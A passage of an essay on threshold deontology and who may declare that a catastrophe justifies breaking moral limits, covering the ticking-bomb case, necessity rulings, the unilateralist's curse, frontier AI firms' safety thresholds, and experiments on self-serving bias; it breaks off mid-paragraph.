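# Self-serving judgment about when catastrophe justifies breaking moral limits

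## Moral limits that give way to catastrophe, and the question of who decides

The ticking-bomb case is a thought experiment that philosophers and lawyers use to test whether any moral rule holds without exception. Scheppele (2010), in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, gives the usual version. A terrorist has hidden a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, and it will explode within hours. The reader has captured him and must either torture him for the information needed to defuse the bomb or refuse on principle while millions die.

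Answers to the case reflect an old division in ethics, which the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). Consequentialists judge an act only by the state of affairs it brings about. The bomb poses no deep problem for them once the numbers are fixed, but the same reasoning leads to conclusions that most people reject. In the entry's Transplant case, five hospital patients will die unless each gets a new organ, and their surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy patient and using that patient's organs. If the choice has no other relevant consequences, consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient.

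Deontologists say that the surgeon must not. They believe in constraints, which are moral limits on what anyone may do to people even when breaking them would produce more good. Some deontologists are absolutists, who hold that a constraint never gives way. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and absolutists accept it literally. Many people, including firm opponents of torture, find this absurd when a million lives are at stake. One such opponent, McMahan (2008), argues in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* that the case against torture cannot plausibly be absolutist.

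Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints bind until the harm of keeping them becomes great enough. The level of stakes at which a constraint gives way is its override threshold. Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture, and *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) restates Moore's position. In that account, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but the act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough people are in danger. Averting horrors counts for more in this judgment than making people who are already comfortable better off.

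Threshold deontologists disagree about how to set that level. The simple version uses the same threshold for every constraint, while the sliding-scale version raises it with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes more to justify a murder than a lie. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes Thomas Nagel's suggestion that the ban on killing an innocent person yields when fifty lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a thousand lives in its example about torture. Nobody has a good account of why either figure should be right. Defenders mostly agree that the threshold must be very high. Cook also quotes a later passage in which Moore doubted that an interrogator in Israel's security service would ever face a real decision that reached it.

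Alexander has also raised a stranger objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger. Killing one innocent person to save them is wrong. But if someone drags one more bystander into danger, the killing becomes permissible, and it saves all thousand, including the bystander. Philosophers treat this as a puzzle about where the theory goes wrong, but it is also a reason to be wary of anyone who can raise the stakes and then use them to justify breaking a moral limit. Another objection is that the sliding-scale version may recommend exactly what a suitably weighted consequentialism would, which would make it deontological in name only. Cook defends the view against several such objections, and it remains popular.

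The threat need not come from an enemy. Michael Walzer, the best-known writer on what just-war theorists call "supreme emergency", argued with some hesitation that Britain's bombing of German cities in 1940 could be justified when the country's survival was in imminent danger. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asked whether the same reasoning would cover a plague. He imagined poor farming families whose way of life, unknown to them, is breeding a new and deadly flu. The only way to stop a pandemic is to isolate them by force or give them drugs that sometimes kill. Sandin thought a version of Walzer's doctrine could be stretched to fit this case, but doubted that the doctrine was defensible at all. His example shows, as the case of the captured terrorist does not, that the people harmed when a moral limit gives way may have done nothing wrong.

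### Three questions inside one claim

Someone who says "This is an emergency, so the rule no longer applies" is answering three questions. The moral question is how much harm must be at stake before the constraint gives way. The factual question is whether that much harm is coming and whether breaking the constraint would prevent it. The question of authority is who may declare that the threshold has been crossed, so that others must accept the declaration and act on it. The certifier is whoever holds that authority.

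The ticking-bomb case, as people usually tell it, leaves only the moral question open. The storyteller guarantees the facts: there is a bomb, this man planted it, and torture will get the answer in time. The question of authority never comes up, because the reader is captor, judge and torturer at once. (The philosopher Henry Shue has a further complaint, that exceptions granted for such emergencies turn into standing institutions.)

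The Supreme Court of Israel addressed the question of authority directly in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). General Security Service investigators had been shaking suspects violently and tying them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads while loud music played. The state defended such methods by appealing to the ticking bomb scenario. Israeli criminal law has a defence of necessity, which protects a person who does what is immediately necessary to save life from a substantial danger when no alternative exists. The state argued that if this defence would cover an investigator in a ticking bomb case, his superiors could tell him in advance when to use force.

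The judges accepted much of this. They were willing to assume that an investigator on trial could plead necessity in a true ticking-bomb case, even if the bomb was set to explode some weeks later, provided the danger was certain to materialise and nothing else would stop it. But they ruled that the investigator had no authority to use force, and that neither the government nor the heads of the service could issue directives allowing it. They reasoned that a court applies the necessity defence afterwards, to one person's improvised response to an event nobody foresaw, whereas a power to use force on suspects is a general rule made in advance, which under Israeli law only the legislature could make.

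An investigator who makes a man suffer to find a bomb may be right that the bomb exists, that the man knows where it is, and that saving scores of lives outweighs the man's suffering. Even then, the investigator has exceeded his powers, though a court may acquit him. His being right does not authorize his superiors to write instructions for doing the same in the next case.

One judge, Yaakov Kedmi, was uneasy about leaving the state helpless in a ticking-bomb case. He thought that a state's duty to protect its citizens gave it authority in those rare cases, and he proposed suspending the judgment for a year so that the legislature could act. Kedmi was the judge most sympathetic to the exception, but even under his proposal an investigator would have needed explicit authorization from the Attorney-General each time.

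This ruling concerned Israeli law, and legal authority differs from moral authority. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) makes the corresponding point about moral authority. He calls the step from knowing what should be done to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His model is the jury trial, where a jailer may be certain that the jury convicted an innocent man, and may even be right, but within limits still has a duty not to unlock the cell. The verdict binds him because it came from a procedure that tends to reach correct answers and that people with very different outlooks can accept.

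The economist Bryan Caplan was unpersuaded, and replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if accurate, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He has a point about voting, since numbers alone don't make anyone wise, but Estlund doesn't claim that they do. Caplan's reply also depends on the claim being accurate, and in a disputed emergency other people can't yet tell whether the speaker really does know best.

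A threshold deontologist might object that authority is irrelevant. If the threshold is a thousand lives and a thousand really are at stake, the act is permissible no matter who announces it. That is true of the act, but bystanders and victims don't have direct access to the facts, so they have to decide whether to stand aside based on someone else's claim about what the facts are.

### When the judge gains from the answer

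An English court faced a stark form of this difficulty in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, cast away in an open boat after a storm, had killed and eaten a boy named Richard Parker, and they pleaded necessity. Lord Coleridge, giving the judgment, asked "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and observed that the principle would leave the decision to the person who profits by it. He also noted that the men had chosen the weakest and youngest person in the boat. The court found them guilty of murder.

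Dudley and Stephens were interested parties. An interested party is a person or body that gains money, power, status or ideological vindication from one answer to the question it is judging. Dudley and Stephens had even more at stake, because they were judging whether they could kill to save their own lives. Money is the more familiar interest, as when a demolition contractor who would get the work advises a town that only flattening a street of houses will hold back a flood. Vindication is easier to miss because no payment changes hands. For example, a campaigner has been laughed at for warning over ten years that a chemical plant will poison the valley, and is now asked whether last night's leak justifies forcing the neighbours from their homes. She has an interest in saying yes because it would vindicate her in front of the people who laughed.

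A party with an interest in the outcome is not necessarily wrong or dishonest. The jury in Dudley's case found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, so the people with the most to gain may have judged that point correctly. The contractor is lying if he believes that sandbags would be enough and says otherwise. He may instead have convinced himself that the bank was failing, by looking hard for signs of it and only glancing at signs that it would hold. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. The result is a self-serving bias, a sincere tilt of judgment towards what benefits the person judging.

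Sincere bias is harder to expose than lying. An investigator can catch a lying contractor by finding a memo in which the contractor admits the truth, but a sincerely biased contractor would have written no such memo and would pass a lie detector. Honest belief therefore rebuts a charge of lying, but it does little to show that the judgment was sound.

### Thresholds that free and thresholds that cost

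Interested parties sometimes want to say that a threshold has been crossed and sometimes want to avoid saying so, depending on what would follow. There are clear examples of both in artificial intelligence.

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They publish safety frameworks, policies in which they name dangerous capabilities their models might acquire and commit to protective steps if that happens. The wording differs from firm to firm. A safeguard threshold is a level of AI capability at which a firm's policy requires it to strengthen protections or stop.

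Suppose a firm's leaders believe a careless rival is about to build a system that could kill millions of people. They conclude that it is permissible to build one first, although doing so exposes the public to a serious risk of death that nobody agreed to bear. Many people think that imposing such a risk breaks a moral limit. The leaders answer that the alternative is worse. In effect, they are claiming that the threatened catastrophe is bad enough to override the limit. If others accept this claim, the firm can continue the work that earns its money.

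Suppose the same firm tests its newest model and finds that it gives amateurs some help in growing a dangerous virus. Under the firm's framework, it can't release a model that gives serious help of this kind until security improves. The testers have to decide whether the help was serious. If they say it was, they are declaring that the model has crossed a safeguard threshold, which delays the launch by months.

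| | Override threshold | Safeguard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Harm that would follow from keeping a constraint | Dangerous capability in a model |
| Effect of saying "it is crossed" | Grants a permission | Imposes a cost |
| Answer that suits an interested firm | Yes | No |

An AI firm can therefore have reason to exaggerate the danger and to play it down in the same week, so asking which of the two firms do is too simple. The firm might say that a rival's future system could be deadly and that its own model, now in testing, is fairly harmless, and both statements could be true. A better check is to compare the evidence the firm demanded in each case. If it accepted a rumour as enough to establish the rival's danger, but its own testers needed near-certainty before they could call its model dangerous, then the firm's interests are the most likely explanation for the difference.

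The table describes a typical firm, but a firm can also have the opposite incentive. It may welcome a finding that its model is dangerous, because the finding suggests that the model is powerful. Critics and governments have interests too. A critic who has spent years predicting disaster is vindicated each time a model crosses a safeguard threshold. A government may gain powers it already wanted by declaring an emergency over AI, which would give it a reason to find that an override threshold has been crossed.

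## Why it is easy to misjudge that the threshold has been crossed

Even an honest person with nothing to gain can be wrong about an emergency. The judgment that the stakes have crossed an override threshold depends on several claims, and it fails if any one of them is wrong.

Return to the town facing a flood, but replace the demolition contractor with the town's own engineer, who earns nothing from the work. She wants to flatten the street of houses by the river and use the rubble as a barrier. The owners refuse, and destroying people's homes against their will is the kind of act that a moral constraint normally rules out. For the flood to justify it, five things have to be true together:

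- The threat is real. The river will burst its bank and drown people.
- The threat is near. The water will arrive before the town can do anything slower.
- The forbidden act would avert it. A wall of rubble will actually hold.
- Nothing milder would. Sandbags would fail, and so would moving everyone uphill.
- The harm stays confined. The barrier won't push the water into the next street.

The engineer thinks each of these five is as likely as not. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. If she had put each at 0.7, the chance would have been about 0.17. Suppose the town lets her override the owners when there is at least a 10% chance that all five hold. She can't act if she puts each at 0.5, but she can if she puts each at 0.64 or higher. Estimates of 0.7 wouldn't look outrageous, since two competent engineers could easily differ by 0.2 about wet soil.

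The same arithmetic can produce a mistaken refusal. An engineer who hates demolition might put each condition at 0.3, get a combined chance of about 0.2%, and leave the town to drown. Small errors in the same direction multiply, so a slight bias in every estimate can decide the answer while being too small to notice in any one of them.

The 0.03 figure rests on the big assumption that the five conditions are independent. A flood violent enough to be certain is probably also too violent for sandbags to stop, and if the five conditions either all held or all failed, the chance would be 0.5. The engineer can allow for this by estimating the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold, and then multiplying. But sceptics can also abuse the method by splitting a danger into ten steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding 0.7, which produces a total of less than 3%. The method is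 most useful for making people state each estimate separately, so that others can challenge it.

Interrogators can be wrong about several things. As McMahan points out, the person they torture might not be a terrorist, his group might not be planning anything, or he might know nothing about its plans. He might also lie to stop the pain, or die before he reveals anything.

McMahan also argues that mistaking an innocent person for a guilty one is morally worse than the other mistakes. Suppose the interrogators know that an attack is coming but have seized an innocent man, or suppose they hold a man whom bystanders filmed throwing a grenade into a school bus, and are wrong only in thinking that his group has another attack planned. Torture achieves nothing in either case. McMahan thinks it clearly wrongs the innocent man, whereas the attacker may have no justified complaint, because his own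 crimes led his captors to their false belief. If McMahan is right, a single figure for the whole list leaves out which belief is most in doubt. Torture is harder to justify on a 17% chance when the doubt is mostly about the victim's guilt than when it is about the plot.

Any standard short of certainty will also produce wrongful acts if people use it often enough. Huemer (2010) makes this point about criminal trials in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, as an objection to the view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. Courts must accept less than absolute certainty of guilt to convict anyone, so in the long run they will almost certainly punish some innocent people. The town's 10% rule is far looser than any criminal standard. If the engineer acts on ten occasions at 17% each, she should expect about eight of them to be mistakes. The policy may still be worthwhile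 if the other two save thousands of people, but the town should acknowledge the expected mistakes before it flattens the first street.

### How much harm is enough

Settling the facts would still leave the moral question of whether the harm is great enough. On the threshold view, as McMahan describes it, the evil averted must be "substantially greater" than the evil inflicted, while a consequentialist requires only that it be slightly greater. McMahan argues that this difference mostly disappears in practice because "substantially greater" is so vague that opponents of torture find it hard to challenge anyone who claims to have passed the threshold. The justification then becomes "almost limitlessly permissive". If an official says that saving three hundred lives is enough and a critic disagrees, neither can prove the other wrong.

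McMahan would rather justify torture in the bomb case on the ground that the terrorist planted the bomb and refuses to disarm it, and so has made himself liable to harm that would prevent the explosion. This justification doesn't extend to the terrorist's small child, but an appeal to the lesser evil might, if torturing the child would break him sooner. Liability can't justify harming people who have done nothing, however, such as the owners of the houses by the river. The argument for harming them has to rest on the size of the catastrophe, which makes it vague again.

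Alexander objects that the threshold is arbitrary as well as vague. Cook quotes him asking whether the threshold for killing is 2, 20, 200 or 2,000 lives saved, and why. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore describes Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added in desperation to save a theory from counterexamples. Moore's reply starts from how stringent a moral obligation is.

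Anthony Ellis examines this problem in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, a version of an article he published in 1992. In his example, terrorists will kill a hostage unless you murder someone else. Most people who accept thresholds say that you must not. But if the terrorists hijack a plane with 400 people aboard and make the same demand, the murder is supposed to be permissible. The act must therefore change from wrong to right somewhere between one and 400 people. Ellis finds no reason why the change should come at one number rather than the next, yet the difference between right and wrong is not supposed to be arbitrary.

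According to deontologists, murder is wrong in itself, apart from its effects, and Ellis doesn't see how anyone could weigh that kind of wrongness against a number of deaths. A common answer is that a wise person uses judgment to decide when the threshold has been crossed. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgment needs a basis, and telling people to weigh the two carefully doesn't explain how to do it.

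Defenders can reply that vague standards work well elsewhere. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and whether a juror's doubt is reasonable, without putting a number on either. Ellis himself considers a driver who breaks the speed limit on deserted roads to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. Nobody can say exactly when such an excuse becomes good enough, but people can discuss it sensibly because the speed limit and the drive to hospital both serve to protect life and limb. Ellis thinks there is no such common measure for weighing the murder of one person against saving many.

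Cook answers by making the threshold a range. For example, you must not kill if fewer than fifty lives are at stake, you may kill or refuse if the number is between fifty and a hundred, and you must kill if it is above a hundred. Cook would find the edges of the range by consulting ordinary people's moral intuitions, which are firm at either end and fuzzy in the middle. This fits how people respond to such cases, but it may not answer Ellis, who wanted to know why the act becomes right at a certain point, because it would show only where most people start to feel unsure.

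The lack of an exact figure may not matter much when deciding who may declare an emergency. A voting age of eighteen could have been set a few years higher or lower, but it works well because legislators fixed it before any particular teenager tried to vote. "Reasonable care" works because judges and juries with no stake in the accident apply it and can compare many earlier cases. Thresholds for overriding moral limits usually lack both advantages. Nobody has fixed the number in advance, and there are hardly any agreed past cases, so the person declaring the emergency can choose the standard after seeing the stakes.

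McMahan's "almost limitlessly" is a little strong, since threshold deontologists agree that saving two lives doesn't justify breaking a moral limit and that saving a million does. They disagree about the numbers in between, and someone who claims the threshold has been crossed can avoid that dispute by describing a larger catastrophe.

### Small chances of enormous losses

When people are unsure whether an act will save anyone, they often multiply the number of lives at stake by the chance of saving them to get the expected number of lives saved. A one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive comes to 8,000 expected lives, well past the thousand-life threshold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's torture example. A chance of one in eight million would be enough to reach that threshold, and one in 160 million would be enough to reach the fifty-life threshold Nagel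 suggests.

Nobody can check an estimate as small as one in a million for an event that has never happened. Airlines can support such estimates for failures because they have records of millions of flights, but there is no such record for the end of the world. Suppose one adviser puts the chance at one in a million and another at one in a billion. With eight billion people at stake, the first estimate gives 8,000 expected lives and the second gives eight, so if the threshold is a thousand, breaking the moral limit is permitted only on the first estimate. The advisers could argue for years without finding evidence that settles the question. Requiring the chance to be above zero doesn't help, since, as Huemer notes, nearly any claim that could be true has some nonzero probability on a person's evidence.

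Religious persecution is an extreme example. Pruss (2022), in *Deontology and the Spanish Inquisition*, considers inquisitors who believed that heretics were bound for eternal misery and that torture had a significant chance of saving them. Pruss argues that if those beliefs had been true, the torture would have been right according to both consequentialism and threshold deontology. He also assumes that people don't deserve moral criticism for acts that would have been right if their non-moral beliefs had been true. Since the inquisitors plainly do deserve criticism, he concludes that both theories are false.

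That added premise is the weak point, because people can deserve blame for how they came to believe something, especially when they are going to torture someone because of it. McMahan's version is stricter. He excuses a mistaken torturer only if the torturer's factual beliefs were reasonable. A threshold deontologist who adopts this condition can criticize the inquisitors. But then believing that the stakes were infinite is not enough to excuse anyone, and the argument returns to how good the evidence was.

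Threshold deontologists don't have to count expected lives. Cook quotes Nagel's view that the reasons for breaking a restriction should be "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", which would disqualify a one-in-a-million chance. But it is hard to say how much certainty to require. If the standard is complete certainty, no real emergency qualifies, and the view becomes absolutism in practice.

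If the cutoff is a probability short of certainty, whether acts pass can depend on how they are grouped. Huemer found the same kind of problem in theories that rank some reasons above all others. Say the cutoff is 1%, and each of ten illegal break-ins has an independent 0.9% chance of turning up the plans for a massacre. No single break-in meets the cutoff, but the ten together have a chance of almost 9%, so an official could get permission just by describing them as one operation. A sliding scale with a higher bar for ten break-ins than for one might block this, but someone would have to decide how much higher.

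A city facing a 1% chance of destruction should still work hard to prevent it, and most of what it could do breaks no constraint, such as paying for better forecasts, building shelters and asking people to leave. An unverifiable estimate may be good enough to justify spending public money on precautions but far too weak to justify killing someone.

### When one mistaken judge is enough

The engineer by the river was the only person who could act. In other emergencies, several people or governments could act, and any one of them can go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the particles, and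 global temperature drops by almost a degree.

They call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each actor's estimate of an act's value to the world equals the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. When the act is harmful, each actor has some probability *p* of wrongly approving it. The chance that all *N* actors hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five actors and a 10% chance of error each, that comes to 41%.

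Everyone in the model wants what is best for the world, and each person is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The problem is that the most optimistic person decides. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the goods were worth.

The 41% depends on the five actors making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one intelligence report, which has a 10% chance of misleading all of them together.

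| Chance of wrongly concluding "yes" | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 41% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

Sharing a source makes it less likely that somebody acts wrongly, but it also makes agreement nearly worthless as a check. Five governments that all see an emergency are impressive if they looked separately, and much less so if they read the same report. Real cases usually fall somewhere between the two columns. A shared wish for the answer "yes" is more dangerous, because it can raise every actor's chance of error. If that chance rises from 10% to 30%, and the remaining errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 83%. (Psychologists have tested in experiments how far a stake in the answer tilts people's judgment.)

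Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that may fit. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start an enormously powerful chain reaction. He resolved to tell nobody, and other scientists may have made the same choice. After war broke out, Rotblat decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the danger of speaking, and he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. By then he couldn't take the information back, though Bostrom and colleagues say that it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

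They advise someone in this position to ask what the act is probably worth *given that everyone else has considered it and declined*. In one version of their model, an actor who is one of four should wait until the estimated benefit is one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero. A majority vote would also help a great deal if the errors are independent, as the table shows, but not if everyone has read the same bad report. Voting also takes time, and people who declare emergencies tend to say there is no time.

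Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any one actor can block something good, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. If a rescue is necessary and each of five members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%.

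The most serious objection is that people who acted alone, against the views of their peers, have historically done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have made history go better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, treats this as an admission that the historical record is against them.

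That reading is stronger than their words support. They also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped. Ellsberg's case also differs from most overrides because he was exposing a government's conduct to public judgment. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, acted alone with worse results when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly expecting them to "do little harm".

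## What experiments show about judgment by people with a stake in the answer

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed a large body of psychology experiments and argued that people who want something to be true try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. They come to believe it only if they can find enough support. Their wish affects which memories and rules they use. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures, without noticing that she could have recalled the failures too. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, says such a person keeps an "illusion of objectivity". The student's reasons may all be true, but with a different hope she might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

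If Kunda is right, the more ambiguous a question is, the more room there is for bias. A man whose bank statement shows an overdraft can't convince himself that he is rich. The engineer in the flood town has far more room, because she has to estimate five uncertain things and then compare the result with a moral threshold that nobody has fixed.

Besides selectively remembering what suits them, people scrutinize unwelcome evidence harder. In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, students read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, to whom the claimed risk didn't apply.

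People who agree on all the facts can still choose different standards for judging them. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours and another ten. The seven-hour worker got $25, and participants said what the ten-hour worker deserved. Equal pay would be $25, and the same hourly rate would give about $36. Participants said $35.24 on average when they imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when the other person had.

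Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, suggest that self-serving judgment is possible because people have to decide how to compare contributions that come in different units, and those with a stake are likely to decide in their own favour. Thresholds for overriding a moral limit leave the same room for bias, because they also lack a common measure.

### Learning your side before you read the file

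The best-known experiments on self-serving bias use a lawsuit from Texas in which a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One participant plays the motorcyclist, another plays the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each then predicts how much a real judge awarded after reading the same material (the answer was $30,560). An accurate prediction earns a bonus, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The two then try to settle out of court while their legal fees grow.

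In one version, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied only the point at which participants learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the file, and others after reading it and making their predictions. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that the researchers expected it to be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

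Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff later tried a different remedy. Everyone in their 1997 experiment learned their role before reading, but half then had to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

| Condition | Average gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: roles known before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| 1995: roles known only after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
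| 1997: no list of weaknesses | $21,783 | 35% |
| 1997: participants listed their own weaknesses | $4,676 | 4% |

These are large effects for such simple changes. However, the 1997 experiment had only 49 pairs, and the gap that remained after participants listed weaknesses could be anywhere from zero to about $16,000. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

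Simply warning people doesn't seem to work. Babcock and colleagues report that telling participants about the bias changed neither the bias nor the number of settlements. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, got a similar result with 391 law students. He assigned them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant, or act as judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing. In most classes, students had spent 40 minutes or less with the case when they predicted the outcome. Half of the government's advocates predicted a government win, compared with 20% of the defendant's advocates and 40% of the student judges. Reminding some students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect on the gap between the two sides.

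His reminder came after the students had finished arguing, which may have been too late. Kunda describes experiments in which expecting to justify their views to others made people judge more carefully, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence.

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and colleagues paid advisers a commission for recommending one of two investments to a client. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who evaluated the investments first. Advisers willing to lie could have done so in either order, so the difference suggests that some people will give biased advice only if they can first convince themselves that it is sound.

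Someone judging an emergency usually can't study the evidence before learning what they stand to gain or lose. A contractor who wants the demolition work already knows which answer would earn him money when he first inspects the riverbank. He can still write down the best case against demolition before he gives his opinion, and judging by the 1997 results, this would probably help more than promising to be fair.

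### Biased in private too

An exaggerated public estimate might just be a bargaining tactic. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) paid people to be accurate in a report that neither side of a deal would see, to find out what they privately believed.

Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients, then gave the experimenters an impartial estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if the estimate came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel's value was $14 million, but sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents were giving up money, apparently because they believed their own side's case.

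The agents had some idea that their role had moved their estimates. When Moore and colleagues asked by how much, sellers' agents reported an average increase of $0.89 million and buyers' agents an average decrease of $0.13 million. The true effects were several times larger. In a follow-up experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were.

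How Moore and colleagues paid the agents made no significant difference. Agents on a flat fee leaned towards their client even though they gained nothing from the sale price. This could mean that loyalty to a client matters more than money. But the experiment had only 56 agents, split between two sides and three kinds of payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm, who judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% among those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference in approvals was small but statistically significant (p = .037), while the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. The auditors had good reason to be especially careful, because they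 had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

(Other experiments have tested whether it helps to disclose such interests or to change who pays the auditor.)

### Not looking, and doubt as an excuse

Everyone in the lawsuit experiments had to read the file, but in everyday life people can often avoid learning things that would make it harder to do what they want.

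In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. When they could see both payoffs, 26% took the $6. In another version, they still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves but couldn't see what the stranger would get. Taking $6 might leave the stranger with $1, or it might leave the stranger with $5 and be better for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. In the games where taking $6 did hurt the stranger, 63% took it.

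Those percentages come from groups of 16 to 32 people, but later researchers found the same pattern. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it under double-blind conditions. Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined the results of 22 articles with more than 6,500 participants. About 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and generous choices fell by about 16 percentage points as a result. Some of these people were probably just lazy or incurious. But people who chose to get the information were also more generous than people who had it forced on them, as one would expect if many of those who avoided it were avoiding a reason to be generous.

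Sharing a decision also gives people an excuse to choose selfishly. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version of the experiment in which two people choose together, and a stranger gets the bad outcome only if both choose selfishly. Although either person could prevent that outcome, both are much more likely to choose selfishly than people deciding alone. Members of an emergency committee might behave the same way, each relying on a colleague to object.

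The equivalent in the flood town would be an official who wants the street demolished and never commissions a study of sandbags, because it might show that they would hold. He can then truthfully say that nobody has shown him a milder alternative.

Even people who look at the facts can interpret uncertainty in their own favor. In Haisley and Weber's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior* (2010), participants could choose an unfair option that left the other person's payment to a lottery. People normally dislike a lottery with unknown odds more than one with a known 50% chance, but participants chose the unfair option more often when the other person's odds were unknown, apparently because they could assume the odds were good. The effect shrank if participants had first said how they felt about unknown odds in a neutral setting, because having committed to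 a view made it harder to change when that became convenient.

*Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) found that people use risk as an excuse not to give. When participants chose between a risky donation and a certain one, they treated risk to the charity much as they treated risk to themselves. When they chose between a risky donation and keeping money for themselves, they became much less willing to accept the risk that the charity would get nothing. When they chose between a gamble for themselves and a certain donation, they became more tolerant of risk.

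People can judge the same unknown probability acceptable or unacceptable depending on which judgment serves their interests. Someone who wants to act may treat a remote chance of disaster as decisive, then dismiss an equally remote chance when taking it seriously would go against their interests. Haisley and Weber's second experiment suggests guarding against this by making people say how they will treat uncertain odds before they know which answer will suit them.

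### Ideology and the choice of principle

Uhlmann, Pizarro, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2009) came closest to testing the point at which people think catastrophe justifies breaking a moral limit. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, they asked people with no money at stake whether it was permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a hundred others. In one version, the man had a name that suggested he was Black, Tyrone Payton, and his death would save members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he had a name that suggested he was white, Chip Ellsworth III, and his death would save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra.

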